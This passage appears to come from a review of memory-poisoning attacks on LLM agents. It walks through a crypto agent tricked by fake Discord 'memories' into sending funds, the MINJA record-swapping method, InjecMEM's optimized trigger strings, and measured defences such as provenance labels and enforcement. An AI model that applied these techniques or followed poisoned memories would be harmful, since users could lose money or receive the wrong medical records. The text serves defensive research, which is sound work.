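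1. The attacker sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. It contained a fake conversation, formatted like the agent's own memory, in which payments went to the attacker's address. It ended with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answered only the question about flowers, but the software saved the whole message.
3. Another user asked the agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency. The software retrieved the shared history, including the fake conversation.
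4. The agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

The researchers used test currency for the attack and don't give a success rate. Earlier, they got the agent to send them a small amount of real cryptocurrency just by asking in a reply on X. Marking replies as untrusted data stopped that simple request, but not the memory attack.

They also tampered directly with a different agent by adding one instruction to its database. When a user asked for a transfer to a particular recipient, the agent sent the test money to the attacker instead.

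The researchers compared memory attacks with prompt injection by placing the same hostile text in either a retrieved memory or a tool result. With the most capable of the four models tested, prompt injection almost never worked, but the memory attack succeeded 55.1% of the time. The test began with the text already in the retrieved memory, so this figure doesn't account for how often an attacker would fail to get it stored or retrieved.

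### Poisoning shared memory with ordinary queries

Some agents save completed tasks and, when given a new task, retrieve the most similar ones as worked examples. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share this memory of past tasks. The attacker has no special access, and tries to make the agent confuse two things, such as two patients' records, when another user asks about one of them.

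The attacker asks an ordinary question about the victim and explains why the agent should look at the other patient's record instead. The agent does so and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter explanations. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples, so it keeps substituting the other patient's record even after the attacker drops the explanation. The final saved exchange pairs an ordinary question with the wrong reasoning, so it closely matches a later user's question about the victim.

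Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled medical records, online shopping and general questions. For each attack, they mixed 10–15 hostile queries with 30–50 ordinary ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the hostile queries produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the wrong reasoning. The rate of wrong reasoning ranged from 57% for swapping patients to 99% for swapping products with GPT-4o.

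### Using a single message

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction. The attacker's message begins with many terms and common questions about a chosen topic, so that the memory system will retrieve it when a user raises that topic. The message ends with a short string of tokens that makes the model give the response the attacker wants.

The attacker can't predict where the saved message will appear in a later prompt, or what text will surround it. The researchers therefore searched for a string that worked on average across 13 imitation prompts and many positions. Strings found without this averaging never worked.

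For a memory system called MemoryOS and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overall success rate was

P(retrieved) × P(chosen response | retrieved) = 0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356

On another system, MemGPT, it was 0.372 × 0.486, or about 0.18. Retrieval became less reliable as genuine conversations accumulated. MemoryOS retrieved the hostile message for about 61% of first questions on the topic, but for only about 35% of the first 50 questions.

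The search requires the weights of the agent's model or a closely related model. A string found using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never worked on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. A string found using the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions together worked, once retrieved, 37% of the time on the 3-billion version and 64% of the time on the 14-billion one. The attack also requires the memory system to store messages largely word for word, since summarising them could destroy the string. The experiment tried only to make the agent produce an insulting refusal to answer, so it doesn't show that the attack can control an agent's tools.

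### Do genuine memories crowd out the poison?

A common objection is that these attacks work because the memory is nearly empty. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retests MINJA on a medical agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Adding six genuine memories, two of them about the victim, reduced this to under 7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, success fell from 53% to zero.

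The attack's success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama, when the agent retrieved ten memories for each question instead of three. The experiment was small, with one pair of patients, one question and usually two hostile queries. The agent retrieved memories by comparing their spelling, which favoured genuine records that mentioned only the victim's ID.

When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapping patients, but only from 96% to 89% for swapping medications, and hardly at all for shopping. In their main experiments, the ordinary queries were unrelated to the victim. If that was also true here, the test measured the effect of a fuller memory, but not of competition from genuine records about the victim.

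Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with one of five open-source memory systems. Before the tasks began, the researchers filled the agent's memory with about 48 sessions of real conversation. They then placed hostile text in a single tool result and counted how often the agent followed it in later sessions.

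| Memory system | Hostile text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent followed it | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 5.3% | 45% |

The objection is partly right. In A-MEM and Memora, the genuine history competed with the hostile text for retrieval and cut the text's retrieval rate by more than 30 percentage points. But once the hostile text was retrieved, the agent followed it about 12% of the time, much as it had without the history. In Letta, by contrast, the history eliminated the attack's effect on later tasks.

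Even a low attack success rate per task can matter when an agent runs for a long time. With Memora, the agent followed the hostile text in only 5.3% of later tasks, but this affected 45% of runs, which had about 21 later tasks on average.

An attacker can also adapt the text to the memory system. In tests without the long history, Yang and colleagues had another model repeatedly rewrite the text for each system. The share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46% for Letta, but only from 8% to 9% for Graphiti. Graphiti often stored the whole text but retrieved short facts that left out the instruction.

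Attackers also succeed more often when they plant memories about a subject that will come up again. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that memories planted to change a model's behaviour succeeded 41–74% of the time when they were relevant to the later request, but at most 1% when they weren't.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that attempted this. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked it to summarise a page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

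All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and some offered health or financial advice. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't report how many memories they changed or how much they influenced later recommendations.

*Hidden in Memory* offers better evidence that commercial assistants can be vulnerable. Its attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

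### Separate memories and content filters

Giving each user a separate memory should prevent attacks like MINJA and the ElizaOS attack, in which one user poisons the memory an agent uses for another. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around this by taking over the victim's account, but they didn't test it, and it would require much more access than MINJA does. Separate memories don't protect against direct changes to the database or a malicious email that the user's own agent reads.

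Without shared memory, users can no longer benefit from one another's completed tasks. Sunil and colleagues consider shared memory necessary for hospital staff, because one person's queries can help with another's. Neither team measured how much worse an agent performs without it.

Filtering memories by their content is less reliable, because a false bank account can look just like a real one. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that checked memories before storage rejected none of 360 poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each memory for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored nothing new. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 memories with perfect scores, 54 of which were attacks.

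Filters may work better against InjecMEM's strange strings, but they can also remove useful memories. Three standard detectors only reduced retrieval of the hostile message from 46.5% to 35–39%. A filter for improbable text blocked the message completely, along with 72% of harmless records.

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of defences when nobody was attacking. One defence asked a model to judge each retrieved memory and discard any that seemed untrustworthy. The model discarded 2.2% of the memories, which affected 15% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Accuracy didn't measurably change, although the test couldn't rule out a drop of about 2.6 percentage points.

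### Recording where each memory came from

A memory system can label each entry with its source and give less authority to anything that came from outside. This works only if the label survives when the agent summarises what it has read. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can keep a hostile instruction but lose its suspicious wording and its source. The instruction then looks like part of the user's history.

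*MemLineage* (2026) addresses this by signing each entry and recording which earlier entries it came from, which adds less than a millisecond per operation. Signatures should also expose entries that an attacker writes directly to the database, unless the attacker has the signing key. But as with encrypted reasoning, a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the content is reliable.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing the model these labels is enough, or whether software has to enforce them. Six models acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, and each model's documents were planted with 150 simply worded hostile items. When software enforced the labels, an untrusted memory couldn't trigger a payment or send data unless a simulated user approved. That user always approved correct details and approved hostile ones 10% of the time.

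The table shows how often planted items succeeded and, when nothing was planted, how often the agent completed requests correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attack success: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed alone: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
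| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Showing the labels was almost enough to protect four models, but not Llama or GPT-6.1 Terra. Enforcement protected all six, although attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time if the simulated user approved half of the hostile requests.

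With enforcement on, the software had to ask the user to confirm each genuine fact that came from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account. This happened in 15 of 105 requests, or about 14%, so every model completed the other 86% without the user's help. The software stored each confirmed fact as the user's own statement and didn't need to ask about it again.

Showing labels without enforcing them led most models to interrupt the user more often. The software sometimes merged a user's answer with an older, untrusted entry and marked the result as untrusted, so cautious models asked the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate prevented this.

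Labels also let the software delete everything that came from the hostile documents after Motwani withdrew them. Without labels, 67–93% of the planted items that the agents had saved were still there. But Motwani didn't measure how many genuine memories the software also deleted.

The planted items weren't adapted to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might look up a bank account in the same hostile email. Source labels could also fail against the links that Microsoft found, because those links put a company's prompt in the user's own message box.

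Stricter rules can reduce an agent's usefulness much more. Motwani cites a study in which filtering memories by source reduced legitimate actions from 93% to 53%. In one *Utility Under Attack* test, ranking memories by source excluded all the evidence needed for 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%.

### Protecting the plan

An agent can compare each planned step with the user's request, as Agent-E's planner does. This can catch an unrelated step whether the attacker wrote it directly or got the agent to add it. But chained steps often pass the check because each one seems useful. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues didn't measure how often the check rejected legitimate steps. A stricter check would probably reject more of them, since many tasks require steps that the user didn't mention.

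Training can make a model better at rejecting hostile memories. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,200 blockchain requests with added memory attacks, along with 3,000 harmless tasks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and performance on ordinary requests improved slightly. But they tested the model only on single-step tasks, so it might not resist a chain of plausible steps.

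A more drastic defence is to have the agent write its plan from the user's request alone, then treat untrusted web pages and emails as data that can't add steps. Software outside the model has to enforce this separation, as in systems such as CaMeL and FIDES. This should stop a hostile page from changing the plan, but an attacker with access to the stored plan could still edit it directly.

Long-term memory can undermine this separation. According to *MemLineage*, FIDES labels untrusted data during planning but doesn't keep the labels when the model turns that data into a memory. A hostile instruction could therefore return in a later session as trusted text, so the labels have to carry over into memory.

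Keeping untrusted data out of planning also makes some ordinary tasks harder. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a list a colleague emailed, the agent can't write a full plan without reading the email. It would have to refuse the task or ask the user to approve the steps.
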